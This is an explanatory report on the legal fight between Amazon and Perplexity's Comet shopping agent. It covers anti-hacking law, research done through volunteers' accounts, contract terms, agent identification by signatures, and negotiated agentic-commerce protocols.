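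Much of the brief defends tools that read public pages, such as search engines and the Internet Archive. Chesney's injunction didn't stop anybody from reading Amazon's public pages, and *hiQ* already largely protects those tools. Comparing prices usually doesn't require an account. The brief is more useful on the general danger of letting a company use a criminal statute to decide which software its customers may use.

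### Researchers who work through volunteers' accounts

The news industry and free speech advocates both told the court that they were protecting journalism. MediaPost's *News Industry At Odds With Free Speech Advocates Over Amazon's Perplexity Ban* describes them as disagreeing over whether keeping Perplexity out would help or hinder journalists. The answer is different for publishers, who want to control who reads their pages, than for reporters who investigate platforms and need to see what the platforms show people.

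The second group often works much as Comet does. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), written with the Knight First Amendment Institute, includes among its examples the Citizen Browser Project, which built a browser that let volunteers share what appeared in their Facebook and YouTube feeds. Other researchers used a browser extension to study how people came across extremist videos on YouTube. In each case, the users agreed, and the software automated something in their own browsers.

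The closest parallel to Amazon's dispute is New York University's Ad Observatory. Its researchers gave Facebook users a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements they saw while signed in. Meta threatened legal action and said that its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to act. A commission official later wrote that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research.

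The ACLU also cites a survey of 167 academics and researchers about the social network X. It found that more than 100 studies had stalled, changed direction or ended, and over half of those interviewed said they feared a lawsuit from X. X had also begun charging heavily for its data in 2023, which contributed to the disruption. But the fear was reasonable, because X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate that year over research that involved scraping.

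The News/Media Alliance agrees that courts have sometimes stretched anti-hacking law too far. It mentions a California city that sued bloggers for opening files the city had mistakenly left public, and a 2023 police raid on a small Kansas newspaper. It considers Perplexity's case different because Perplexity went behind a login, for commercial purposes, after Amazon had told it to stop.

But the Ad Observatory also worked behind a login, and Meta objected to it too. The only difference is commercial purpose, and neither authorization under the CFAA nor the rule that News/Media Alliance proposed depends on whether someone hopes to make money. On this point the ACLU and the Knight Institute have the better argument. A legal rule strong enough to keep Perplexity out of Amazon's accounts would probably also have let Meta stop the Ad Observatory.

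Jake Karr, a lawyer at the Knight First Amendment Institute, called the August ruling "a win for user control" and for independent research. It helps researchers whose tools run on volunteers' computers, but platforms can still close accounts, as Facebook did to the NYU researchers in 2021.

Amazon has good reasons to want to know when software is operating in a customer's account, and to shut out an agent that defrauds people or overloads its servers. It has a much weaker case for shutting out an agent that does what the customer wants and merely ignores the advertisements. Under Amazon's reading of the hacking laws, a court wouldn't need to ask why Amazon shut an agent out.

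### Contracts and technical blocks

Websites had other ways to control agents well before August. On March 4, 2026, five days before Chesney's injunction, Amazon added an Agent Policy to its agreement with marketplace sellers, who commonly use software to manage their prices and stock. The policy requires AI agents to identify themselves as automated and follow Amazon's rules on access, and it lets Amazon revoke access for software that doesn't, according to PPC Land.

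Such rules probably work better on sellers than on shoppers, who agree to separate terms. A seller knows what software she has installed and may lose her income if Amazon suspends her account. Neither set of terms makes Perplexity a party to the contract.

Technical measures vary in strength. Many websites publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of the site that automated visitors may enter, but a developer can ignore it. Companies such as Cloudflare sell services that look for unusual patterns in a website's traffic. Registration pages and paywalls keep out visitors without an account. All of these are less effective against a local agent, because it uses the customer's internet address and cookie.

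### How an agent can prove what it is

Amazon asks agents, in its terms, to put a label in the user-agent string. Adding the label is easy, but so is faking it, because any program can put any text in that string.

A digital signature is more reliable. The developer publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website uses the published key to check that the request came from that developer's agent. OpenAI's cloud-run ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way, and Cloudflare has promoted a common standard called Web Bot Auth.

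Signatures work best for agents that run in the cloud, because the secret key can stay on the developer's servers. An agent running on the user's computer would need either to store a key there, where somebody could copy it, or to get a signature from the developer's servers each time.

No technique removes the incentive for developers to hide their agents. An honest label helps a website admit good agents, but it also makes those agents the easiest to block, which is why Perplexity objects to labeling the Assistant. Developers would have more reason to identify their agents if websites promised not to turn them away without a specific reason, such as fraud or excessive traffic. Amazon's terms instead let Amazon decide at its sole discretion whether to turn an agent away.

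### Negotiated channels

A shop can also build a way for agents to order from it directly. In September 2025, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a set of technical rules for buying through an AI agent. The shop supplies a list of its products. When a customer chooses a grinder, the agent sends the shop the item and the delivery address, and the shop sends back the full price with tax and shipping. Once the customer approves, the agent passes on a payment token, which stands in for her card and works only for that shop and up to a set amount. The shop can accept or decline the order, and it handles delivery and returns as usual.

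The agent never needs to enter the customer's account at the shop, so this arrangement avoids most of what Amazon complains about. Google launched a similar set of open standards, the Universal Commerce Protocol, in January 2026. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, offers Agentic Storefronts, which lets merchants list products in several AI services from one place. Perplexity is one of those services, so it uses negotiated channels where they exist.

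The disadvantage is that the shop still decides which agents to admit. A customer can't use such a channel at a shop that hasn't joined, and a small developer may struggle to get the same terms as OpenAI or Google. Comet's main attraction is that it can go wherever its user can.

Some large retailers evidently think they gain from letting agents in. PPC Land contrasts Amazon with Walmart, which welcomes outside agents and whose advertising revenue grew 46 percent to nearly $6.4 billion in its 2026 fiscal year. Part of that growth came from Walmart's purchase of Vizio, a television maker that sells advertising, so the figure doesn't show that agents increase advertising revenue, though it does suggest that admitting them hasn't ruined Walmart's advertising business.

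### Has anything changed since August 2026?

There is little evidence so far that the ruling has changed how websites treat agents. The seller rules, the signatures and the shopping protocols came before it. In *Ninth Circuit frees Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's hacking claim*, Rijo (2026) mentions the ruling alongside Google's new payments to publishers per AI use. But publishers were signing licensing deals long before August, and nothing connects Google's payments to the case.

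Amazon's conduct is the best available evidence of the ruling's effect. In September it treated Meta's Muse much as it had treated Comet a year earlier, making a request and then blocking the agent. The main difference was a popup warning Muse's users about Amazon's terms, which fits a ruling that treats the customer as the one who enters the site. Amazon's amended complaint, which now relies on contract law, looks like a more direct response to losing on the hacking claims.
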